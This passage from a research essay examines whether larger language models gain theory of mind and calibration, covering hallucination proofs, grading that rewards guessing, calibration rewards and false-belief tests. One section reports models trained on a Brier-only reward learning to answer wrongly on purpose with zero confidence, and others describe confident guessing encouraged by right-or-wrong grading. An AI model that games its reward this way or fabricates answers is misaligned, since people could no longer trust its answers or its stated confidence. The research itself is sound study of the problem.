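The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned Kosinski's initial suggestion that GPT-3 might have theory of mind. In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, on the blog of Communications of the ACM, they said they would be deeply impressed if it were true, but were "not at all sure that's what really happened". Their doubt was sensible, since GPT-3's scores dropped sharply in Kosinski's revised test, even if stricter scoring explains much of the drop. It applies less to GPT-4, whose score held up far better.

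Marcus's recent claims are more general. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he wrote that language models remain unreliable and poor at following instructions, and that the industry's finances may soon collapse. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. The essay does not discuss theory of mind or calibration, and falling share prices would not be evidence of whether models can track beliefs.

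Predictions that AI progress in general will stall have a poor record. General capability has grown faster since 2024, and LeCun himself now counts mathematics and programming among the strengths of language models. But success in those fields may not carry over to theory of mind. A model can learn to code by trial and error because a program can check whether the code works. Dupoux and colleagues note that learning by action needs clearly defined rewards, which everyday settings rarely offer. For example, no program can check whether a model has correctly guessed why a friend is upset.

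Like Agüera y Arcas, the blogger Scott Alexander has complained that critics keep naming tasks that bigger models soon solve. Marcus quotes this objection in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* and then answers it. The objection is a good reason to distrust any list of things that models will never do, but it does not explain why a pattern-matcher should succeed.

A stronger reply is that text contains more than associations. People write down causes, as in "he didn't see her move it, so he looked in the wrong place". Stories also vary, and in some the character who leaves watches through the window. If a story states everything that affects a character's belief, a model that predicts correctly from the whole story will give the same answer as someone reasoning about causes.

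The remaining difficulty is that the revealing cases are rare. If a twist occurs in one story in a million, a training set of 100,000 stories has a 90% chance of not including it, while a set of ten million will include it about ten times. More data helps with any particular twist, but Dupoux and colleagues argue that it cannot cover them all, because life keeps producing new rare cases and also changes over time. To handle twists that weren't in its training data, a model must learn a general rule, such as "people know what they have seen". Showing that it has learned such a rule takes more than a high average score, and may require looking inside the model.

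### The proof that some models must make false statements

Rare cases also matter in the mathematical argument. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a certain kind of language model must produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", at a certain rate, whatever its design. To show that bad data is not the only cause, they assumed nearly ideal conditions:

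- Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from a source that never changes.
- The model writes freely, with no question to answer.
- The facts are arbitrary, like who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Nothing in the training data indicates which of the unseen statements are true.
- Far more of the plausible statements are false than true.

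They also assumed that the model is calibrated, but in a special sense. Instead of comparing confidence with accuracy, Kalai and Vempala's version compares how often the model produces certain statements with how often the source does. Let g(y) be the probability that the model produces statement y, and p(y) the probability that the source does. The model is calibrated if, for every probability z,

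average of p(y) over all statements with g(y) = z is equal to z

Statements that the model produces equally often can differ in how common they are in the source, but their average frequency in the source must match the rate at which the model produces them.

The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose that 20% of the source's next statements will not have appeared in the training data. A calibrated model must also produce new statements about 20% of the time. It can't tell which new statements are true, and almost all the candidates are false, so almost all of its new statements, and therefore about 20% of its output, will be false.

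Nobody can count statements that are missing from the data, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share. Take one statement out of the training data at random. It would be new to a model trained on the rest only if it appears nowhere else. The share of training statements that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the share of future statements that will be new. With a further assumption that no unseen fact is especially common, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound says that, with at least 99% probability,

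false-statement rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / possible false ones) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when there is a lot of data and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their example is birthdays. Suppose that the training data answers 100 million questions about people's birthdays, and that 20 million of these concern people who come up only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates. For a model that faces the same mix of questions, the theorem gives, again with at least 99% probability,

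error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

Here N is the 100 million training examples and δ measures miscalibration. A calibrated model (δ = 0) therefore gets at least 18% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the people who appear once, so the errors need not be about them. The bound uses those people to estimate how many questions will be about someone absent from the training data.

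Experiments in simplified settings agree with the theory. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When the researchers deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, its false statements fell by half in some cases.

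### How far the proof reaches

The proof does not cover facts that follow a rule, such as 17 being less than 124,398, or facts that appear repeatedly, such as Einstein's birthday. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, because most real references appear many times. They suspect that invented references may come from limited capacity, a problem that larger models could avoid.

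Some limits are specific to one type of model and disappear with a better one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. Such a model cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem. But no model can learn a person's birthday from data that doesn't contain it.

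More data helps if it makes unseen facts rarer, but that may not happen quickly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of collection, a constant share of the items appears only once however large the collection grows. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that how often a model makes false statements depends mainly on how often it says anything that was not in its training data. If at most one in a thousand of the unseen statements is true, then with 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. This holds for any amount of training data, even if the model is not calibrated, but it assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but not for anything that a model could work out from a pattern.

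The best reply is that a model doesn't have to say anything new. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by looking up answers in a database, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". In the birthday example, a model that remembers everyone it has seen and abstains on the remaining 20% of questions makes no errors. The bound allows this because the source gives a date where the model abstains, which raises δ to about 0.20. The model is still perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because it is certain of every date it gives and every one is right.

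So the theorem still allows a model to estimate accurately how likely its answer is to be right. A base model might make up a date for a stranger's birthday and then, if asked, correctly put the chance that it is right at 1 in 365. Kalai and Vempala say their result is consistent with the finding of Kadavath and colleagues that models can often recognise their own mistakes. They also say it does not make hallucination inevitable, because post-training can reduce hallucination at some loss of calibration as they define it. However, most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which may discourage developers from training models to abstain.

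### What each argument predicts as models grow

| Argument | Prediction | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text leaves out much of social life | Scores rise slowly with size. Errors cluster around minor characters and things that writers leave unsaid. Feedback from people helps more than extra text. | Slow progress |
| Text predictors learn associations, not causes | Average scores rise, but models keep failing when a small change to a familiar story changes what someone knows. | Slow progress if models merely struggle with causes; impossibility if they are a dead end |
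| Calibrated models must make false statements | With the same training data, errors about arbitrary facts stop falling at roughly the share seen once, whatever the model's size. | Impossibility, but only under the theorem's assumptions |

Slow progress may not matter much if developers keep scaling up for long enough or find a faster method. LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end is stronger than a claim of slow progress, and easier to refute. For theory of mind, it would be wrong if a model trained mainly on text handled new variations of the tests as well as people do.

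No experiment can overturn the theorem, but experiments can show how closely real facts fit its assumptions. Ordinary calibration could still improve rapidly even if the theorem holds. A larger model might invent just as many birthdays as a smaller one when made to guess, yet be much better at identifying which of its answers are guesses. Only measurements on models of different sizes can show whether that happens.

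## The case that training goals matter more than size

On the third view, a language model's calibration depends mostly on how much its training and grading reward it. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, so base models should be fairly well calibrated at any size. Much of post-training rewards only correct answers, so it should make models overconfident. If so, developers could improve calibration by changing the reward, without using a bigger model.

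The same view can apply to theory of mind. In the study by Street and colleagues, instruction training raised PaLM's score without changing the model's size. But the most detailed work is on calibration, because researchers can train one model with several different rewards and compare the results.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

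Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A guess at a stranger's birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but over thousands of such questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

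Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in areas including mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing invented details.

Results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show what accuracy leaves out. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025:

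| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scored two percentage points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

Test scores affect training indirectly, because developers use them to choose between training methods, designs and datasets. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead developers to reject a useful change. In its experiment, four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four then gave fewer wrong answers but also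 fewer right ones, so a developer who judged the change by accuracy would reject it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks creates the same incentive more directly, because the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Measuring how much overconfidence this incentive causes requires training the same model under different rewards, which several teams have done.

If the incentive is the main problem, small models should also be able to identify their limits. Kalai and colleagues say this can even be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can answer every question in the language with "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence each time. They also say that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. The Māori example is an easy case, however, because one rule covers every question, whereas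 most users ask about subjects that a model has partly learned.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests charge for wrong answers and say how much. The examiner picks a threshold t, the confidence above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

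average score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. If t is zero, errors carry no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

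Even a mild penalty for errors would change the SimpleQA result. If each error lost a model one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. Both would have scored higher by answering no questions, though neither faced this penalty when tested.

Exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add such penalties to the main tests that developers already compete on, since separate tests of hallucination have had little influence. They also want every question to state its penalty, because the right penalty depends on the situation. They point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up how much weight a lift can carry. If the penalty is stated, a model can guess freely in the first case and hold back in the second.

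Some evidence suggests that models can adjust in this way. GPT-5-mini abstained often on the ordinary version of SimpleQA, but it became more accurate than o4-mini when the questions included an explanation of the scoring. Its accuracy had been lower before because it withheld answers, some of them correct, not because it had less knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for every threshold t, it answers whenever its chance of being right is above t. An examiner can check this by changing t and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a percentage.

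### How predicting words could calibrate whole answers

Pretraining favours calibrated probabilities for the next token, but it is less obvious why it should calibrate a model's confidence in a whole answer, which can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) offers an explanation.

The researchers first group a model's answers by meaning, using either simple text-matching rules or a second language model. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group. The researchers then measure the model's confidence by self-consistency, the share of 50 attempts that fall in the largest group. Only the most common answer is marked right or wrong.

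Suppose a model's confidence is 70% on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could then lower its pretraining loss with a simple adjustment. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it multiplies the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by 6/7 and that of everything else by 4/3, so the totals change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4. In the 60% of cases in which the favourite is right, the loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. In the other 40% it falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

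0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Pretraining lowers the loss wherever it easily can, so a well-trained base model should have few such gains left.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to change the probability of the first word. This requires it to predict, from the question alone, how often it will answer Paris, but not whether Paris is right. Predicting its own answer is easy for a question about a capital city. If a problem takes a page of working, though, the model can't predict its answer before doing the working, so the theory gives no reason to expect good calibration on such problems.

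The team has fully proved only the link between calibration and loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy gains, and weaker theorems support this assumption. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text. If people often repeat a misconception in writing, a base model may repeat it with high confidence without contradicting the theory.

### What happens after pretraining

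OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that post-training can damage calibration. Its calibration charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, cover multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability that GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right. Afterwards the match was much worse. The charts cover only one model and can't show which part of its post-training did the damage.

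Nakkiran and colleagues tested the question far more widely, running more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The models answered two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, either in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size had no clear effect. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

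The most telling comparison involves three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model, and the second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. The third had also gone through preference training, which uses a different kind. The preference-trained version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. All three have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference. The preference-trained version had also seen extra data, which could have contributed, but the theory predicted that a change of training goal would have this effect.

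Written-out reasoning had a different effect, making base models underconfident in mathematics. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts at a problem and makes assorted mistakes in the other 20. Its confidence in its most common answer is 60%, but that answer is right. If this happens on almost every problem, the model's average confidence is far below its accuracy.

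To test the mechanism, the team trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, which answers a base model would give. They did this for Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, with all three styles of answer. The add-ons never saw which answers were right. Where an add-on predicted the model's answers well, the model also tended to be well calibrated, which supports the claim about foresight.

A larger study also found this damage, but its results differ in part on the extent. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models for *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. On multiple-choice questions, most of the instruction-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Müller and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overconfidence. A simple correction can fix confidence that is always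 20 points too high, but it can do little when confidence is 99% on almost every question. Kadavath and colleagues had warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do this kind of lasting damage.

Reasoning models varied more by company than by size. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities bunched up in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 compared several options at length, and their calibration was about as good as the base models' or better. Müller and colleagues think differences in training are the most likely cause, but they could not check because the companies do not disclose how they trained the models.

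The disagreement with Nakkiran and colleagues is about confidence measured by repeated sampling. Müller and colleagues found that agreement between ten attempts was a well-calibrated guide to accuracy even in post-trained models that wrote out long reasoning, where Nakkiran and colleagues had often found poor calibration. The conflict may come partly from differences in method. Müller and colleagues rely partly on the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if every confidence is 20 points too high. They also had models judge each option of a multiple-choice question separately, while Nakkiran and colleagues used open questions. Until someone applies both methods to the same answers, the safest conclusion is that post-training harms token probabilities more reliably than it harms agreement between attempts.

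### Paying for accurate confidence

If rewards cause the problem, better rewards should fix it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that combines accuracy with a Brier score. The model gives an answer and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

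The accuracy term is essential. A model with a chance p of being right does best by stating c = p, which gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model always gains by trying for the right answer. With the Brier term alone, the average would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model could then get the best possible reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

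Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models really do learn this trick. They trained Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on questions that came with a set of documents, from which the researchers had removed two at random. These are the percentages of questions that it got right after training:

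| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Right answers plus Brier part | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Right answers plus doubled Brier part | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier part alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reward of Damani and colleagues, in the second row, barely reduced accuracy. Doubling the Brier part reduced accuracy most on hard questions, as expected. The average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On a question that the model would probably get wrong, it now gets a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, and some of the trained models did answer "Unknown". The harm varied a lot between datasets, from almost zero accuracy on one set of mathematics problems to no visible harm on another.

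Tan and colleagues also connected such rewards to the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. A quiz could pick a threshold t at random, choosing low thresholds more often than high ones (with density 2(1 − t)). The model states its confidence c, and its answer counts only if c is above t. Averaged over t, a right answer scores 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², exactly what the reward of Damani and colleagues gives. Training with that reward therefore amounts to training on the proposed tests at every threshold at once.

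In further runs, Tan and colleagues used rewards designed to penalize either overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily. The trained models mostly leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as the mathematics predicted, and those rewarded only for right answers were the most overconfident. Within each set of runs, the starting model and the questions were the same, so only the reward differed. These runs are therefore the most direct evidence for the third view, although the models had only about 2 to 4 billion parameters.

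### Getting models to try low confidence

Even a well-designed reward can work poorly if the model never produces the behaviour it is meant to reinforce. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three models for their confidence before any further training. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and the models were usually confident even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's existing behaviours are rewarded well, so a model that almost never says "20%" has almost no chance to learn that saying it would be rewarded.

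Wang and colleagues saw the effect when they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues. The model's accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. During training, the model became less confident on average and its calibration error fell, but it did not get better at discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

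Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning that comes before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence in each attempt with a target:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 attempts that were right) + ½ × (1 if this attempt was right, 0 if not)

If 20 of the 50 attempts were right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. Across all 50 attempts, the targets average 0.4, which is the model's success rate on the question. The researchers then choose the same number of examples for each target, so that the model practises stating low, middling and high confidence. It learns confidence from all of these examples but learns reasoning only from those with right answers, so that it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

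Wang and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, then tested them on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other problems, mostly general knowledge and questions about a text.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
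| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Damani reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Damani reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Training only for correct answers hardly changed calibration in mathematics and made it worse elsewhere. Combining CalibSFT with the Damani reward cut calibration error in mathematics by three quarters, and accuracy there rose from 59% to 67%.

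### How well the gains carry over

On unfamiliar questions the combined method still cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.182, but any training that lowered the model's confidence across the board would have reduced the error substantially. The untrained model was right on only about 45% of these questions, while its stated confidence was around 90%. A model with 45% accuracy that gave 63% confidence for every answer would have an ECE of 0.18, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

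Discrimination is therefore the better test of whether the model learned something general, and it improved only slightly, from 0.657 to 0.713. CalibSFT alone reduced it to 0.612, while nearly halving the calibration error. Lower confidence carried over to new subjects better than the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. That ability probably depends more on what a model knows about the subject, so size may matter more for discrimination than for average confidence.

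Another method, C3RL, has produced conflicting results. In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reward a model for being right, and also for stating a confidence above 5 out of 10 when right and 5 or below when wrong. The model earns a bonus for solving a question it failed every time before this training, and loses points for failing one it always solved.

In its developers' tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, C3RL cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.448 to 0.076 on questions like those in training. ECE also fell from 0.375 to 0.154 and from 0.188 to 0.092 on two unfamiliar text tests, and from 0.386 to 0.109 on questions about images. C3RL beat the Damani reward on all four. On a smaller Llama model, it gave more accurate answers than the Damani reward but had a higher average calibration error, 0.159 compared with 0.112.

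When Wang and colleagues re-ran C3RL on Qwen3-8B, it had almost no benefit outside mathematics. ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.480, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.469. They trained only on mathematics, while the original team included science and logic, and the two teams used different models. The reward may also be part of the problem, because it treats every confidence from 6 to 10 alike, so a model that is 60% sure gains nothing by saying 6 instead of 10. Adding CalibSFT before C3RL lowered ECE to 0.174. A method's success on one team's unfamiliar questions is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another's.

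### Answers that nobody can check

All these methods depend on knowing whether each answer was right. A program can check a sum or a date, but not advice about a difficult colleague or a judgement of whether an essay is convincing. Critics can therefore object that training corrects only a model's stated confidence, and only on questions with an answer key.

CalibSFT appears to change more than the confidence percentage a model states at the end of its reply. Wang and colleagues report that it also improved calibration when they measured confidence by token probabilities or by agreement between repeated answers.

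The point about answer keys is harder to answer. The "unfamiliar" tests covered new subjects, but all of them still had answers that could be marked right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about questions that call for a different kind of judgement. Müller and colleagues explain that researchers seldom go further because, if people or other models had to judge the answers, nobody could separate the judges' mistakes from the model's miscalibration.

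Such marking mistakes would also affect training, as Tan and colleagues warn. Suppose a marker wrongly rejects one in ten right answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a model is right 90% of the time, only 81% of its answers will be marked right, and the reward will train it to report 81% confidence. For open-ended questions, where markers disagree, the model might learn to predict the marker's opinion instead of the truth.

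Measuring agreement between a model's repeated answers requires no answer key or special training, so it could in principle help with open-ended questions. But judging whether two pieces of advice mean the same thing is much harder than comparing two numbers. And, as Müller and colleagues point out, if a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree perfectly.

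## Whether larger models do better on false-belief tests

If scale gives language models theory of mind, the larger models in a family should do better on false-belief stories than the smaller ones. Kosinski's results could not show this, because OpenAI had changed its training methods between models and never published the size of GPT-4. In 2026, three research teams compared open models, whose sizes are public. Larger models did better on average, but they were also more likely to answer as if a character were wrong, which inflated their scores on false-belief stories and lowered them on the true-belief controls.

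### One story in four versions

All three teams used the same 192 passages, which Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, had written to test GPT-3. The stories were new, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. In one, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. Marta wants the wine cold, so she moves it to the fridge. The passage breaks off in the middle of its last sentence, and the model has to supply the place:

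| What David saw | "David thinks the wine is in the…" | "David goes to get the wine from the…" |
|---|---|---|
| He was out buying snacks when Marta moved the wine (false belief) | garage | garage |
| He watched Marta move the wine, then went out for snacks (true belief) | fridge | fridge |

The right answer depends only on whether David saw the move, not on the verb. The false-belief story with "goes to get" is probably the hardest version. Its last sentence doesn't mention a belief, so a reader has to realise that David's belief matters.

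The versions of each of the 12 stories also mention the two places in different orders, so a model can't do well just by favouring the one mentioned last. A model is right if it gives the correct place a higher probability than the other, so guessing scores 50%.

The best version of GPT-3 got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with 82.7% for people. The smallest versions, with about 350 million parameters, did no better than chance. Training also mattered. The largest base model, with an estimated 175 billion parameters, scored 13 points lower than a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

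### Forty-one open models

Trott and colleagues gave the passages to 41 models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They first tested whether what the character had seen affected each model's predictions. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably gave the new place more probability when the character had watched the move than when the character had not.

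Average accuracy was 56.4%, not much better than guessing. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, scored 74.5%. It equalled GPT-3's score with 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's estimated size.

The researchers then tried to predict each model's accuracy from its size, the number of tokens it had trained on, and whether its developers had tuned it to follow instructions. Only size had a statistically significant effect. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Together the three features explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, and larger models did not always do better. For example, OLMo 2 13B was more accurate than OLMo 2 32B.

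The researchers also compared how strongly each model favoured one place in a passage with how strongly people did. Larger models matched people more closely, though even the best explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers.

These results support the scaling view only weakly because they combine true-belief and false-belief passages into one score, and models' scores on the two types change in opposite directions.

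### Better at false beliefs, worse at true ones

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to 17 open models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, and they scored each kind of passage separately. Larger models were usually better at false-belief passages and worse at true-belief ones. The clearest figures come from the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main phase of pretraining. They show the percentage of passages each model got right:

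| Passages | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Average, false belief only | 27 | 30 | 74 | 91 |
| Average, all passages | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

On the full test, accuracy rises gradually from 52% to 73% as the models get larger. The 32B model is still right less than half the time when David has watched the move and the passage says that he "thinks" the wine is somewhere. On the false-belief passages alone, accuracy jumps from 30% to 74% between the 7B and 13B models and then reaches 91%, which is higher than people's average on the full test. An experimenter who used only those passages might well conclude that the 32B model has human-level theory of mind.

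The false-belief scores are misleading because the right answer to every false-belief passage is the original place. A model that chooses the original place more often will score higher, even if it has learned nothing about what each character knows.

One can separate the drift from the ability by measuring how much more often a model chooses the original place when the character missed the move than when he saw it. The 1B model chose it in 27% of false-belief passages and 24% of true-belief ones, a difference of 3 points. For the larger models, the differences were 15, 28 and 46 points. So the models got better at using what the character had seen, and the improvement was fairly steady. The jump in false-belief accuracy between 7B and 13B was largely drift. The 13B model chose the original place 44 points more often than the 7B model in false-belief passages, where it was the right answer,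 but also 30 points more often in true-belief passages, where it was wrong.

Kosinski's revised test is less open to this problem, because a model had to pass the true-belief controls to get any credit. Many informal demonstrations, in which someone gives a chatbot a single story like Maxi's, have no controls.

### What the word "thinks" does

Replacing the verb phrase "goes to get" with "thinks" raised the 13B model's accuracy on false-belief passages from 54% to 94% but lowered its accuracy on true-belief passages from 90% to 19%. In both cases the model chose the original place more often, as if "thinks" implied a mistaken belief.

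A model could reasonably learn this from how writers use the word *thinks*. Someone who knows that the wine is in the fridge, and that David knows it too, would normally say that David *knows* it is there. Saying that he *thinks* so hints that he may be mistaken. Linguists have described this hint in people's speech.

Trott and colleagues found that this bias was stronger in larger models. People show it too, about as strongly as the average model does, so the bias is not obviously inhuman.

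But people can't have had this bias as strongly as OLMo 2 13B. If they had, like the model, got only 19% of the true-belief passages with "thinks" right, even perfect scores on the other three kinds would have brought their average to only about 80%, below the 82.7% they achieved. People also have a bias in the other direction. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Birch and Bloom found that adults who knew where an object really was overestimated the chance that a mistaken character would look there.

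Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the word itself was responsible by changing a model's internal state but not the text. Each layer of a model represents the text as a list of numbers called activations. The researchers computed a "think vector", the difference in activations between paired passages that differed only in the verb. They then added this vector to the activations of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, or subtracted it, while the model read a passage. They built the vector for each story from the other eleven so that it would not contain details of that story.

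Adding the vector to passages with "goes to get" made the model behave more as if it had read "thinks". Accuracy rose on false-belief passages and fell on true-belief ones. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect, both on these passages and on those that already contained "thinks". The exception was that adding the vector to false-belief passages with "thinks" reduced accuracy, perhaps because it disrupted a model that was already doing as well as it could.

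The experiment is good evidence that the verb changes the answers, since the researchers altered nothing else. But it covers only two verbs, and the researchers did not check whether the vector also made the model worse at answering factual questions about the story.

### When the ability appears during training

OLMo 2's developers published copies of each model saved at many points in pretraining, so researchers can track how false-belief performance develops. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7B model scored above 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief test. Even then, its false-belief scores fluctuated, while its grammar scores stayed high. The crossover between false-belief and true-belief passages also developed during pretraining, before any training on instructions or human preferences.

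The researchers searched OLMo 2's training data and did not find the 192 passages. They suspect the model learned a pattern from similar stories, in which someone leaves, an object moves, and the narrator then states the person's false belief.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older model family that also has public checkpoints. The Pythia models were each trained on only 299 billion tokens, compared with about 4 to 5 trillion for the OLMo 2 models. All the Pythia models stayed around chance, including one with 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 1B gained little from its 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B clearly improved, and only late in pretraining. A model seems to need both enough parameters and enough training text to improve on these tests.

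The 13B model's late progress looked partly like the drift described above. Near the end of the main phase of pretraining, its accuracy jumped on false-belief passages with "goes to get" but dropped on true-belief passages with "thinks". A model that had simply begun to choose the original place more often would show the same pattern.

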